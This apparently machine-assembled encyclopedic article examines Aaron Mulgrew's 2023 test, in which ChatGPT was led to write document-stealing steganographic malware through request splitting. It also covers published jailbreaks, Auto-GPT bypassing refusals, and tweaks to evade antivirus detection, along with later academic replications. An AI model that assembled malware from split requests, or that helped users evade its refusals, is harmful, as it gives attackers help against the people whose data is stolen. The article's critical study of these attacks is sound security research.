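# Aaron Mulgrew's 2023 demonstration that ChatGPT could be led to write malware

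## Chatbot refusals and fears of AI-written malware before April 2023

On 4 April 2023, Aaron Mulgrew, a solutions architect at the security company Forcepoint, published an account of building document-stealing malware with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released four months earlier. ChatGPT refused when he asked for malware directly, so he asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and combined them. He presented himself as a novice who had written none of the code, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Using Only ChatGPT, a Beginner Successfully Created a Zero Day Attack* (2023).

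In the post *I built a Zero Day with undetectable exfiltration using only ChatGPT prompts*, Mulgrew set out to prove that it was easy to get around ChatGPT's "insufficient guardrails" and to create advanced malware without writing code. These are separate claims, since someone may get past a chatbot's refusals and receive only code that does not run or that a search engine would have turned up anyway. Security researchers had been arguing over both claims since ChatGPT's release. By April 2023, they had much better evidence that users could get around the guardrails than that a beginner could do much with the resulting code.

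### Terms

Malware is software built to harm a computer's owner, for example by stealing files. A program that steals documents has to find them and then secretly copy them out of the computer or network, a step security specialists call exfiltration. Steganography, which Mulgrew used in his program, hides data inside an ordinary-looking file, such as an image.

Strictly, a zero-day is a software vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, or an attack that uses one. Mulgrew used the term more loosely, to mean malware that scanners did not detect. He measured detection with VirusTotal, a service that scans an uploaded file with dozens of antivirus engines and reports how many flag it.

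Guardrails are measures meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful help. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests it recognises as harmful, and separate filters that check the model's input or output.

### How early ChatGPT turned requests down

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. That text includes a great deal of public computer code, so the model can also write code. In its launch post of 30 November 2022, OpenAI (2022) described how it had turned such a model into a chatbot. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scores replies roughly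 as a trainer would, and adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to produce replies that scored higher.

Refusal training uses the same method. If trainers rank a refusal above a helpful answer whenever a user asks for help with a crime, the model becomes more likely to refuse. The fullest public description from the period is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document that accompanied the newer model GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had a copy of GPT-4 use a written checklist to classify replies as refusals, safe answers or replies with forbidden content. It then rewarded refusals of prompts it knew to be harmful and answers to prompts it knew to be safe. Because an early version of GPT-4 had refused too many innocent requests, OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden prompts into nearly identical ones that no longer asked for anything forbidden, and checked that GPT-4 did not refuse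 those.

With the rewritten prompts, OpenAI was training the model to judge requests by their content and to help with any that were permitted. A request for code that searches a folder for documents is permitted, whatever the person plans to do with the code. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to respond to requests for disallowed content. That is a large improvement on requests whose harm is visible, but it doesn't measure how the model handled a forbidden task split into a series of permitted requests, as in Mulgrew's method.

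OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this kind of fine-tuning changes how the model behaves, but that the capabilities from its original training remain latent. A model that refuses to write malware can therefore still write the parts.

The moderation filter that ran alongside the model was of little use against requests for malware. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described the version that OpenAI offered from August 2022, which checked whether a text was sexual, hateful or violent, or promoted self-harm, but had no category for malicious code. OpenAI used this moderation system in ChatGPT from the start and warned at launch that it would miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. The company later added a category for advice on wrongdoing in general, which it announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal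 moderation model*, and by 2026 it was running extra automated checks on some cybersecurity requests.

OpenAI also used reviewers and automated systems to look for users who repeatedly sent prompts that broke its rules, and it could warn, suspend or ban them. But these checks would have found few violations by someone whose prompts each looked innocent.

### Dual-use code

An ordinary backup program searches a computer for documents, copies them and uploads the copies to a remote server, often without showing anything on the screen. A program that steals documents does the same things in the same order. The differences are who controls the server and whether the computer's owner agreed, neither of which appears in the code.

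Programmers call code dual-use when it serves legitimate and malicious programs equally well. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, applied the idea to ChatGPT within days of its release, in an interview for CyberScoop's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware*. He said that almost everything malware does is something legitimate software would also do. A chatbot that refused to write any code useful in malware would therefore have to refuse most of what programmers ask for.

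The same article contains an early description of request splitting (also called a decomposition attack), in which a user divides a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless and then combines the answers. Benjamin Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, told CyberScoop that he had got around some of ChatGPT's safeguards by asking for software piece by piece. He explained that the model does not detect that the assembled pieces will do something it should not be doing. When asked directly for a tool to break into iPhones, ChatGPT had answered that creating such tools was illegal and that it could not assist. The trade press had therefore reported both the refusal of a direct request and the way around it, as Mulgrew later experienced them, by the first days of December 2022.

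### Warnings from the security industry

Dolan-Gavitt had also given ChatGPT a beginner's exercise in finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. It identified the flaw, but its attack failed because of a small miscount, which it corrected when he asked it to look again. He expected that even if ChatGPT could not yet attack real software, some model would be able to within a couple of years. OpenAI's researchers had judged that the capabilities of Codex, an earlier model for writing code, did "not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", though they said this could change as models advanced.

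Security companies soon published their own demonstrations. On 19 December 2022, Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022) warned in *OpwnAI* that automatic code generation could help less-skilled attackers launch cyberattacks. The three worked for Check Point Research, part of the Israeli security company Check Point. They used AI models to produce each stage of an attack, from the deceptive email to the program that gave the attacker control of the victim's machine.

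Check Point's next report moved from what researchers could do to what criminals were doing. In Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), published on 6 January, the company described three cases from underground hacking forums:

- A forum member shared a program that searched a computer for twelve common types of file and sent copies out over the internet. He said that he had used ChatGPT to recreate malware from published descriptions. Check Point confirmed that the program was a working, if basic, file stealer.
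- Another member posted what he called the first script he had ever written, a jumble of encryption and decryption functions, and said that OpenAI's tool had helped him finish it. Check Point thought that someone could turn it into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, once its errors were fixed.
- A third started a discussion about building an online black market with ChatGPT. As an example he posted code that looked up the current prices of cryptocurrencies.

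Journalists and bloggers repeated these cases widely, but the cases are modest evidence. Check Point called the tools "pretty basic" and named no victims. The man with the file stealer had already posted other attack tools, and Check Point believed he was technically minded and was showing less capable criminals what to do. The encryption script's author was closer to the beginner people feared, and his script needed repairs. Thousands of legitimate websites run something like the price checker, and Check Point noted that all the code in the encryption script could serve benign purposes. Both were dual-use code that ChatGPT had no obvious reason to refuse to write.

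The security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) discussed the report four days later in *ChatGPT-Written Malware*. He wrote that he did not know how significant this would become and that the code "isn't that good, but it's a start". For him, the important point was that the technology gave new capabilities to "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who run tools made by others. Later in January another security company, CyberArk, claimed that ChatGPT could help produce polymorphic malware, which changes its own code to make it harder for scanners to recognise.

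### Doubts about what a beginner could do

Sceptics accepted that ChatGPT would write malicious code but doubted that it gave much uplift, the ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what their existing tools gave them. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, in one of the first replies under Schneier's post, found the warnings far-fetched. He wrote that ChatGPT took over some of the boring parts of programming but made big mistakes that only an expert would spot.

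Marcus Hutchins was well placed to test this, having written malware for about a decade before he became known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017. He said in an interview for CyberScoop's *Reality check* that he needed three hours to get one functional piece of code out of ChatGPT. He obtained a routine that encrypted files, but when he tried to join it to the other parts of a ransomware program, ChatGPT made elementary errors, such as putting steps in the wrong order. Combining the pieces is the weakest point of request splitting, since they are worth little until they work together. Mulgrew reported the opposite experience a few months later. Vumetric's *Can ChatGPT bash together some data-stealing code?* (2023) quotes him calling the combining of the pieces "surprisingly the easiest part".

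Hutchins also objected to the demonstrations themselves. He told CyberScoop that people who understand software development show ChatGPT developing software without realising how much they are contributing, whereas someone with no programming experience would not know what to ask for. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point agreed that an attacker has to know exactly what he wants and be able to specify it. This point weakens his own company's December demonstration, in which the researchers had prompted the model to consider things that would occur only to an expert programmer. It applies even more strongly to request splitting, because a person can't break a program into harmless-looking parts without already knowing which parts it has.

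The same article included some support for the worried side. The threat intelligence firm Recorded Future had found more than 1,500 references on the dark web and in closed forums to using ChatGPT for malware and trial attack code. Much of that code was already public. Even so, the firm concluded that ChatGPT was lowering the barrier to entry by giving examples and tutorials to newcomers who did not know where to start.

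On 14 March 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *ChatGPT and large language models*, by two of its technical directors, David C and Paul J. They noted that a language model's output looks convincing whether or not it is right. Experts can check the output, so the tool saves them time on simple tasks, but for complex malware they would do better to write the code from scratch than to correct the model's attempt. Because beginners cannot check the output, the directors saw only a "low risk of a lesser-skilled attacker writing highly capable malware", but added that this assessment would change as the models improved. They also pointed out that the company running a chatbot would probably keep a record of an attacker's questions.

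The specialists whom OpenAI hired to test GPT-4 came to a similar view that month. They found that the model could explain some software vulnerabilities but performed poorly at building attacks on them. These assessments did not rule out the kind of malware Mulgrew later produced. The NCSC was talking about highly capable malware, and a program that finds documents and sends them away need not be very sophisticated to do harm.

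### Europol's report

On 27 March 2023 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published an assessment titled *ChatGPT* (2023). The agency's Innovation Lab had held a series of workshops in which specialists in cybercrime, terrorism and other fields explored how criminals might use the chatbot. Europol wrote that the safeguards against malicious code "only work if the model understands what it is doing", and that it is trivial to bypass them by breaking a request into individual steps.

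Europol treated request splitting separately from jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a chatbot ignore its rules, for instance by having it play a character who has none. OpenAI could block jailbreaks one at a time. It had quickly closed the best-known one, and no working version was available when Europol wrote. OpenAI cannot block request splitting this way, because it wants ChatGPT to answer each of the individual requests.

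Europol had identified the criminal uses in workshops with GPT-3.5. When it later tried them on the newer GPT-4, all of them still worked, in some cases with more advanced answers. This result is compatible with OpenAI's figure of 82% because OpenAI counted responses to prompts that asked for disallowed content, while Europol's experts were free to look for ways around the refusals.

Europol was more alarmed than the NCSC about how much ChatGPT could help attackers. It thought that even basic tools let a person without technical knowledge attack a victim's system. It acknowledged, however, that the tools were still quite simple and that all the information ChatGPT provided was freely available on the internet. The public report contains no transcripts and no count of how often splitting a request succeeded, so "trivial" is the judgement of experienced investigators rather than a measurement.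 Europol kept a longer version of the report for law enforcement.

Mulgrew's post appeared eight days later. Tan had described the idea of splitting the request in December, and Europol had just published it, but neither had shown the public a finished piece of malware. Mulgrew wrote that he wanted something that worked from end to end, so that readers would not have to imagine how the parts fitted together.

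## What Mulgrew did in April 2023 and what his test can show

Mulgrew's two rules for the test were to write no code himself and to use only advanced techniques, such as steganography, which he described in *I built a Zero Day with undetectable exfiltration using only ChatGPT prompts* as previously reserved for nation-state attackers. His test is good evidence for his claim that ChatGPT's guardrails were easy to evade. It is much weaker evidence that advanced malware was easy to create without writing code, because he used a good deal of technical knowledge and nobody attempted the same program without ChatGPT.

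### Building the program

He began by asking ChatGPT directly for malware. It refused on ethical grounds, according to DragonSlayer101's article on the technology site TechSpot, *A researcher used ChatGPT to create dangerous data-stealing malware*. The security news site Dark Reading, whose interview with Mulgrew also appears on CISO2CISO as *Researcher Tricks ChatGPT Into Building Undetectable Steganography Malware*, attributed the refusal to a content filter. But OpenAI's moderation filter had no category for malicious code at the time, so the refusal more likely came from the model's training.

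Mulgrew then split the task into separate requests. He asked ChatGPT for code to find image files, hide data inside an image, find documents and upload files to a cloud account, and it supplied all of it. The code for hiding data relied at first on code that another programmer had published. Mulgrew combined the pieces by hand into a program that searched a computer for documents, hid them in images and sent the images to an outside cloud storage account.

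The first version could carry only small documents. In *ChatGPT and its impact on cybersecurity*, Mulgrew called it "relatively useless" because the documents most worth stealing would probably be larger. He solved the problem with several more prompts.

He next uploaded the program to VirusTotal to see how it compared with recent attacks such as Emotet, a well-known malware family. Five of 69 antivirus engines flagged it. He asked ChatGPT for changes, and two engines flagged the new version. After he asked for further changes, none did. Dark Reading reported the same sequence but put the total at 60 engines. The total is 69 in both Mulgrew's own article and the report by the technology site BGR, so 60 may be a rounded figure.

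During these revisions, ChatGPT again refused some of Mulgrew's requests. According to DragonSlayer101, it recognised that disguising the code was unethical and declined to do it, but Mulgrew succeeded after a few attempts. He told Dark Reading that his prompts had not explicitly mentioned avoiding detection, yet ChatGPT seemed to understand what the disguise was for. That was only his impression, and a chatbot's replies are poor evidence of what it has worked out. If he was right, ChatGPT helped even though splitting the task had not completely hidden its purpose.

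The program still needed a way onto a victim's computer. ChatGPT did not refuse to help with this and gave step-by-step instructions for packaging the program as a different kind of file that would start it automatically. BGR reported that three antivirus products flagged this complete version, which is what a victim would have received. The figure of zero detections therefore seems to describe the program without its delivery mechanism.

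Mulgrew had by then shown that ChatGPT's guardrails could be bypassed. One good example is enough to show this, and his agreed with what Benjamin Tan had described in December and Europol in March. He reported one successful project and no success rate, so his test can't show how reliably the method worked.

### The claim of a zero-day

Mulgrew's program relied on a victim opening the file that contained it, not on an unknown vulnerability. It was therefore not a zero-day in the strict sense, which NIST, the US standards agency, also uses in its glossary entry for *zero day attack*.

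Mulgrew told Dark Reading that "ChatGPT didn't uncover a new, novel exploit" and that what mattered was how it had made the program less visible to existing detection tools. In his own article, he treated the zero-day as ready once the code had passed the VirusTotal test, a standard that much new malware comes close to meeting.

The distinction matters to network defenders because a software maker cannot fix a flaw it doesn't know about, so the victims of a true zero-day may have done everything right. Companies already had defences against a program like Mulgrew's. Enterprise Security Tech listed several in its summary of his post, including monitoring network traffic, blocking what looks suspicious, restricting access to files and training employees.

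Mulgrew's comparison with nation-state attackers needs similar care. He wrote, in a passage quoted by BGR, that such attackers had previously needed many resources to develop each part of an attack like this, but hiding stolen data in images, a form of steganography, was already an established technique. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, gives an early example in the malware Duqu, which encrypted the information it collected and hid it in an image before sending it out. Seven months before the test, Fulton (2022), vice president for product marketing at Mulgrew's employer, Forcepoint, called steganography "relatively easy to do" in the company's *Stopping Pictures from Hiding a Thousand Words—or Worse*.

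### How much of a novice he was

Mulgrew told Dark Reading that he called himself a novice because he did not write malware or conduct penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) as part of his job, and looked at such things only as a hobby. He placed himself nearer to a beginner than to an expert hacker.

That description is fair about his experience with malware but misleading about his technical background. His company biography, Forcepoint's *Aaron Mulgrew*, credits him with more than five years of in-depth technical experience in "threat removal, steganography and cloud infrastructure protection". The page is undated and may describe him somewhat later than April 2023. Still, two of those subjects closely match his program, which used steganography to hide documents and a cloud service to receive them.

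Mulgrew's expertise shows in the decisions he made himself. He chose steganography as the best way to get documents out, and picked the cloud service with the rules of corporate networks in mind. DragonSlayer101 reported that he chose the programming language partly because he could correct the code by hand if necessary. When five engines flagged the program, he formed a theory about the cause and told ChatGPT what to change. He also knew how the last two engines that flagged it differed in approach, and asked for a separate change to deal with each.

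Someone without this background would have had trouble at each of those points. Marcus Hutchins had raised this objection to such demonstrations months earlier. Even Mulgrew estimated that an attacker would need little more than a basic knowledge of writing malware to get past ChatGPT's restrictions, and most people don't have that knowledge.

Mulgrew may not have worked alone. CISO2CISO's copy of the interview calls him one of the malware's authors and credits the delivery mechanism to Forcepoint researchers, plural, though his own article describes the work in the first person singular. The interview's wording may just be a journalist's habit, but if other security specialists did help him, that would further weaken the case that a novice could do this.

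His claim to have written no code is better supported, because ChatGPT produced the code under his direction and he assembled it. He showed that a technically experienced person can build simple malware without writing the code themselves, which is a narrower result than showing that a beginner can.

### What the scans measured

An antivirus engine can recognise a file because it matches malware already on record or because it has suspicious features. A newly written program matches nothing on record, so new malware often scores low on VirusTotal. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) reported that researchers already commonly pointed to such scores. Mulgrew's first version got past 64 of 69 engines before he had asked ChatGPT to disguise anything, so newness probably accounts for most of the result and the later revisions for the last five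 engines.

A VirusTotal scan also differs from an attack on a protected computer. In his Virus Bulletin article, Martijn Grooten pointed out that security products consider context, such as the reputation of the website or email sender that a file comes from. Where email and web traffic enter a network, this context stops most malware, even when the scanner does not recognise the file. VirusTotal's engines had no such context for a file that Mulgrew uploaded himself. Grooten argued that what ultimately matters is whether a product blocks the harmful part of the program or prevents it from acting.

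The engines on VirusTotal are not always the same as the products people buy. VirusTotal says that antivirus companies often adjust them for the service, for instance by making them quicker to treat unfamiliar features as suspicious. A customer's own antivirus program might therefore catch a file that the VirusTotal version missed, or the reverse.

Results also change over time. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, took 14,423 files that were new to VirusTotal and had 65 engines rescan them daily for over a year. About half of the files had no detections on the first day, and only 19% of those stayed unflagged throughout. Many of the changes were brief glitches in which an engine changed its verdict and quickly changed it back. Removing these glitches raised the number of files never flagged from 1,352 to 5,289. The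 study shows that a file no engine flags one day may be flagged later, but its sample mixed harmless and malicious files in unknown proportions, so it cannot give the odds that engines would later have caught Mulgrew's program.

The same data help in judging how much the difference between no flags and a few matters. When a file counted as malware if at least one engine flagged it, the verdict changed during the year for 41.6% of the files. Requiring flags from at least two engines cut this to 3.1%. Mulgrew's complete package received three flags, so it would have counted as malware under either rule. Zhu and colleagues also found groups of engines whose verdicts were strongly correlated or identical, so finding nothing with 69 engines is weaker evidence than 69 independent results would be.

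Uploading a file to VirusTotal can shorten the time it stays undetected. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service shares results with the companies whose engines it runs, and those companies use the results to improve their systems. Each version Mulgrew uploaded gave them a chance to learn about it.

Enterprise Security Tech reported that Mulgrew also tried the program against two leading endpoint tools, which it did not name, and that the program successfully sent data to the cloud account. Endpoint tools run on a computer and watch how programs behave, so this trial is better evidence than the VirusTotal scans, which cannot show whether a program works with security software present. It would be accurate to call the program undetected by the tools he tried, but the trial took place before he added the delivery mechanism, so it left open whether the tools would have stopped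 the full attack. It also left open whether a company watching its network would have noticed the uploads.

### The missing comparison

Mulgrew said it took him about four hours to get from his first prompt to a version with no detections. He estimated that a team of five to ten malware developers without a chatbot might have needed a few weeks, especially to get past every scanner. If that estimate were right, ChatGPT would have saved an enormous amount of work.

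But the estimate is a guess by someone who, by his own account, did not write malware for a living. It also assumes the alternative to ChatGPT is a team starting from nothing. A more realistic alternative is Mulgrew himself with a search engine, public steganography code and many published examples of how to find and upload files. He might have needed a few days instead of four hours, or he might have given up. Nobody tried this, so the test doesn't measure how much ChatGPT added.

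Mulgrew's test had one known operator, one program and no comparison group. To measure uplift, researchers would give the same task to a group of people with similar skills, let some use the chatbot and limit the rest to ordinary tools, and compare how many finished and how long they took. To learn about beginners, they would recruit people who could not program.

Unlike Mulgrew, Hutchins had been unable to get ChatGPT to join the pieces correctly in the only comparable trial until then. He was attempting ransomware and Mulgrew a file stealer, and the two men may have asked for different amounts at a time. One attempt each is too few to show whose experience was more typical.

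Mulgrew's result also depended partly on chance. He thought ChatGPT would almost certainly produce different code from similar prompts, which he saw as an advantage for attackers because they could easily create new variants. Because of this variation, another person making similar requests might have received code that failed, or a refusal.

### Forcepoint's products and Mulgrew's views

Forcepoint sells software that stops sensitive data from leaving an organisation, and it already had a product to counter steganography, the technique Mulgrew used. In his 2022 post, Fulton warned that thieves were turning to steganography because images usually pass through even strict defences. His example was a person uploading an image with hidden data to a personal cloud account. Forcepoint's product took each image apart and rebuilt it from only the pieces needed to display the picture, which left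 the hidden data behind. It did not have to recognise the image as suspicious. If the product worked as advertised, it could stop what Mulgrew's title called "undetectable exfiltration".

The company therefore stood to gain from a frightening demonstration of data theft by steganography, and Mulgrew was open about working there. That interest does not make his results false, but it is a reason to rely more on what he observed, such as the refusal and the scan counts, than on his comparisons with nation states and teams of developers, which he did not test.

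In the article under his name, Mulgrew drew fairly moderate conclusions. He called on researchers and developers to build better safeguards and ethical guidelines, and favoured monitoring and regulating the use of the technology. He wanted these measures to leave room for its benefits, and named healthcare, education and environmental sustainability as fields it could advance. He did not propose a specific rule or explain what kind of monitoring would catch a series of harmless-looking requests.

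Mulgrew returned to the subject in *A Glimpse at 2024's AI Security Landscape*, a set of predictions written for the security company Everfox. He expected criminals to use AI more to generate malware and described the barrier to entry as low. He now focused on attackers who avoid commercial chatbots by buying a criminal tool such as FraudGPT or training a language model themselves on a gaming PC. He probably made training sound easier than it was, because a gaming PC can adapt a small existing model but cannot train one on the scale of ChatGPT. However, people who run their own models do not have to split their requests, because they face no company's refusals or account checks. Mulgrew recommended that businesses set and enforce clear policies on AI use rather than simply ban the tools. He also recommended software that takes files apart and rebuilds them, the method Forcepoint had advertised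 in 2022, but now to keep attackers from tampering with AI training data.

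## Press coverage and independent tests, 2023–2024

The general press covered Mulgrew's post within days but left out several of its qualifications. Over the following year, academic researchers produced better evidence by trying to build malware with OpenAI's models and recording how well the code worked and how much help it needed. They confirmed that a model could write working malware in pieces, though mostly for people who could plan the program and fix the code. People monitoring cybercrime during the same period found little sign that criminals were using the models this way.

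### How the story changed

Digital Trends had published *ChatGPT just created malware, and that’s seriously scary* by 7 April 2023. Knutsson (2023) covered the demonstration for Fox News on 13 April in *AI-created malware sends shockwaves through cybersecurity world*. The table compares these two articles with those from BGR and TechSpot.

| Article | Called it a zero-day? | Comparison with nation states | Said it was a test? |
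|---|---|---|---|
| Knutsson, Fox News | No | "as sophisticated as any nation-state malware" | Yes, a private one |
| Digital Trends | Yes, "zero-day malware" | "as sophisticated as any nation-state attacks" | Yes, and not publicly available |
| BGR | Yes, a "0-day attack" | The kind of attack nation states would use | Presented it as a researcher's work that he was unlikely to release |
| TechSpot | Yes, a "zero-day exploit" | Used techniques typical of "rogue nation states" | Yes, made for research |

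TechSpot's description of the program as an exploit was the least accurate, because an exploit takes advantage of a vulnerability and Mulgrew's program did not rely on one. TechSpot was more careful about nation states, comparing only the techniques, while Fox News and Digital Trends stated as fact that the finished program matched the work of such attackers. Mulgrew had encouraged this claim by writing, in a passage BGR quoted, that a novice had created "the equivalent malware" in a few hours.

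Some coverage also changed Mulgrew's description of himself. He had called himself a novice at writing malware, and TechSpot kept that meaning. But Fox News reported that he claimed to have no advanced coding experience, and Digital Trends concluded that people with "little to no advanced coding experience" could easily do the same. Readers of those two articles would not have guessed that his employer credited him with years of technical work on steganography and cloud systems.

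Of the four, only BGR reported that three antivirus products had flagged the complete version. Digital Trends and TechSpot reported only the earlier result of no detections. Knutsson called the program undetectable without giving any scan results, and advised readers to use good antivirus software.

Android Authority's *A novice just used ChatGPT to create terrifyingly sophisticated malware* (2023) cited Digital Trends instead of Mulgrew's post, and repeated the zero-day claim and the nation-state comparison. Neither these articles nor Dark Reading's interview with Mulgrew includes a response from OpenAI or mentions asking for one.

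### Entries in incident databases

The press reports were also used in public records of harm from AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories and sorts them into incidents and hazards. Its entry on Mulgrew, *Researcher Uses ChatGPT to Create Undetectable Malware, Exposing AI Safeguard Flaws*, correctly describes the case as a researcher's experiment, then classifies it as an incident because use of the AI system "has directly led to harm", which it lists as cybercrime and the deployment of malware.

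The entry in the OECD's monitor is poor evidence that anyone was harmed. No victim is known, and Mulgrew ran the program only as a test. The monitor's other category, hazards, covers events that could plausibly lead to harm and would have fit the case better. The entry's summary and explanation are both labelled "AI generated", and the OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's information as its official view.

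The AI Incident Database, a separate catalogue with human editors, did not give Mulgrew's test its own entry. It filed the Fox News story under Incident 443, *ChatGPT Abused to Develop Malicious Softwares*, which covers reported abuse of ChatGPT by cybercriminals. That incident is dated 21 December 2022, more than three months before Mulgrew's post, and includes 25 news reports. Some are about the criminals that Check Point found on hacking forums, and others are about what researchers got ChatGPT to do, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of crimes.

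### Building malware from pieces

In *GPThreats-3* (2023), Botacin, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, compared requests for whole malware with requests for its parts. He used GPT-3, an older OpenAI model than the one behind ChatGPT. When he asked for malware in general terms, GPT-3 tended to write text about malware, and when he insisted on code, it produced fragments that did very little. He then asked for ten building blocks, short functions that each carried out one common malware behaviour, and had a script request each one 100 times. Between 10% and 90% of the attempts worked, depending on the block. No block worked on the first attempt, but every one did within five, and the script had assembled a complete working program after 67 seconds.

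GPT-3 had been unable to do the whole task, while ChatGPT had refused to do Mulgrew's. Splitting the task into short, well-defined functions helped in both cases, because such functions are easier for a model to write and less likely to trigger a refusal.

The 67 seconds do not include Botacin's preparation. He had chosen the ten behaviours, written the core of the program to call the functions in the right order, and automated fixes for GPT-3's recurring errors. When he asked GPT-3 to join the blocks itself, it joined at most five. Marcus Hutchins had run into similar trouble with ChatGPT.

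Botacin's main hypothesis was that such models would appeal most to less skilled attackers. His alternative was that skilled attackers might build a system around the model and supply it to less skilled ones. His results fit the alternative better, because somebody had to design the program before GPT-3 could fill it in.

A short Japanese conference paper, *A Study on Implemantation of Malwares using ChatGPT-4* (Ito and Sugio, 2024), came closest to repeating Mulgrew's test. Ito and Sugio, who cited his post, wanted to find out whether someone without expert skills could make advanced malware while writing as little code as possible. They asked GPT-4 for each function separately instead of using a jailbreak, which would have depended on a loophole that OpenAI might close. All four of the programs they made, including one that recorded keystrokes and one that hid malware inside an image, ran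 correctly on a test machine. They concluded that GPT-4 could produce malware with very little coding by the user, but that the result was not advanced.

ChatGPT did worse when researchers did not correct its code. Chatzoglou, Karopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing antivirus detection*, asked the March 2023 version for malicious code that would disguise itself. They tested each answer and passed the error messages back to ChatGPT, but it never produced a working version. When they asked for a simpler program that let an attacker connect to a computer and run commands on it, ChatGPT produced one that worked.

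### How much the user had to know

Pa Pa, Tanizaki and colleagues (2023), in *An Attacker's Dream?*, measured how much repair AI-written malware needed. In May 2023 they made seven malware programs and two attack tools, using ChatGPT and two other systems that relied on OpenAI's models. The longest programs ran to about 400 lines. Almost all the code needed debugging, though one of ChatGPT's programs ran without any repair. Debugging took an average of 42 minutes for ChatGPT's versions, and the researchers could get a program working within 90 minutes.

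Pa Pa and colleagues listed all the functions they wanted in one request instead of splitting them up as Mulgrew had. ChatGPT refused in three of the nine cases. They overcame those refusals with jailbreaks that other people had published online.

One of the other systems, Auto-GPT, takes a goal from the user, divides it into smaller tasks and writes its own prompts for them. Auto-GPT produced suitable code in none of the nine cases when the researchers named only the kind of malware they wanted, but it produced code in all nine when they listed the functions. These included the cases that ChatGPT had refused, even though Auto-GPT could use the same underlying model. The researchers suspected that Auto-GPT's standard instructions to the model acted like a jailbreak, and they reported the problem to its developers and to OpenAI before publishing.

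These results partly support Hutchins's argument that a beginner would not know what to ask for. Auto-GPT needed a specification before it could do anything useful, but for the six simpler programs, ChatGPT had told the researchers what functions such software usually has, and a beginner could have asked the same question. The researchers had to design the three more complex programs from their own knowledge, with some background questions to ChatGPT, and debugging still required someone who could tell why a program had failed.

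None of these experiments had the comparison group needed to measure uplift. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes one that came closer. In June 2023, DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, had people with different amounts of technical experience play cyber war games with help from either ChatGPT or search engines and other online resources. From the results and a review of published work, it concluded that AI helped most clearly with social engineering (tricking people, for example with a convincing email), for both skilled and unskilled attackers.

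### Detection in the later tests

Mulgrew had reduced his program's flags on VirusTotal to zero before he added the delivery mechanism, a result that looks unusual beside these studies. Botacin combined different versions of his ten blocks into 10,000 programs, of which 4,820 worked, and between 4 and 55 engines flagged each of them. He submitted them over 14 days, and the later ones drew more flags because antivirus companies had updated their products in the meantime.

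In Pa Pa and colleagues' tests, an average of 13% of VirusTotal's engines flagged the programs, with a range of 3% to 27%. Mulgrew's first version, which five of 69 engines flagged, was therefore fairly typical. Ito and Sugio used Hybrid Analysis, which runs a file as well as scanning it. The service rated every executable meant for a victim's computer as a threat. Ito and Sugio thought one reason might have been the lack of a digital signature, which commercial software usually has.

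The studies differ most from Mulgrew's account in the results of disguising the code. When Pa Pa and colleagues asked ChatGPT in simple terms to disguise it, ChatGPT refused every time. With jailbreaks it complied, but more engines flagged the disguised programs than the originals, because security companies had long experience of such basic disguises. Ito and Sugio tried two existing disguising tools, but one made no difference and the other made very little. Mulgrew's more specific instructions probably explain his better result, and Pa Pa and colleagues acknowledged that more detailed requests might have changed theirs.

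Antivirus products had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without AI, using a search engine. Chatzoglou and colleagues tested 12 products on 14 malware samples they had prepared without ChatGPT, mostly from publicly available code and tools. One sample got past all 12. A simple program that ChatGPT wrote got past five products, and got past nine after the researchers disguised it themselves with a well-known technique.

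In Pa Pa and colleagues' laboratory, five commercial antivirus products caught between 22% and 29% of the programs, depending on which AI system had written them, and a leading endpoint tool caught none. These results make it more believable that Mulgrew's program got past two endpoint tools, as Enterprise Security Tech had reported.

### What criminals were doing

There was little evidence of criminals using AI to write working malware before 2025, when split requests turned up in real attacks. In 2023 the security company Sophos searched four criminal forums for discussion of language models. On two of them it found fewer than 100 posts on the subject, compared with almost 1,000 on cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* reported only a few examples of AI-generated malware and attack tools. All were proofs of concept, and none of the malware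 seemed novel or sophisticated. One forum member claimed to have made a program for recording keystrokes that no engine on VirusTotal detected. Sophos saw only a plan from another member, who had failed to get past ChatGPT's restrictions and intended to write his malware "with baby steps", starting with a small harmless-looking script. His approach was request splitting, or something close to it.

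Many forum members thought ChatGPT was overrated or unsuitable for malware. Some worried that AI-generated code would be easier to detect, or that the police could see their questions. Sophos cautioned that its findings did not represent all criminals and that livelier discussions might be happening in less visible channels. People who successfully used AI in attacks also had good reason not to mention it on a forum.

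In June 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, a briefing paper on the same question. Mercer and Watson (2024) wrote that detections of novel malware had not noticeably risen since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which they took as a sign that AI could not yet create operational malware independently. The inference is reasonable for their main subject, fully automatic malware that exploits unknown vulnerabilities, but Mulgrew's program was simpler and had a person directing every step. Mercer and Watson also accepted that language models lowered the barrier to writing malicious software, and cited a Microsoft report on five known hacking groups that had all used the models for help with scripts.

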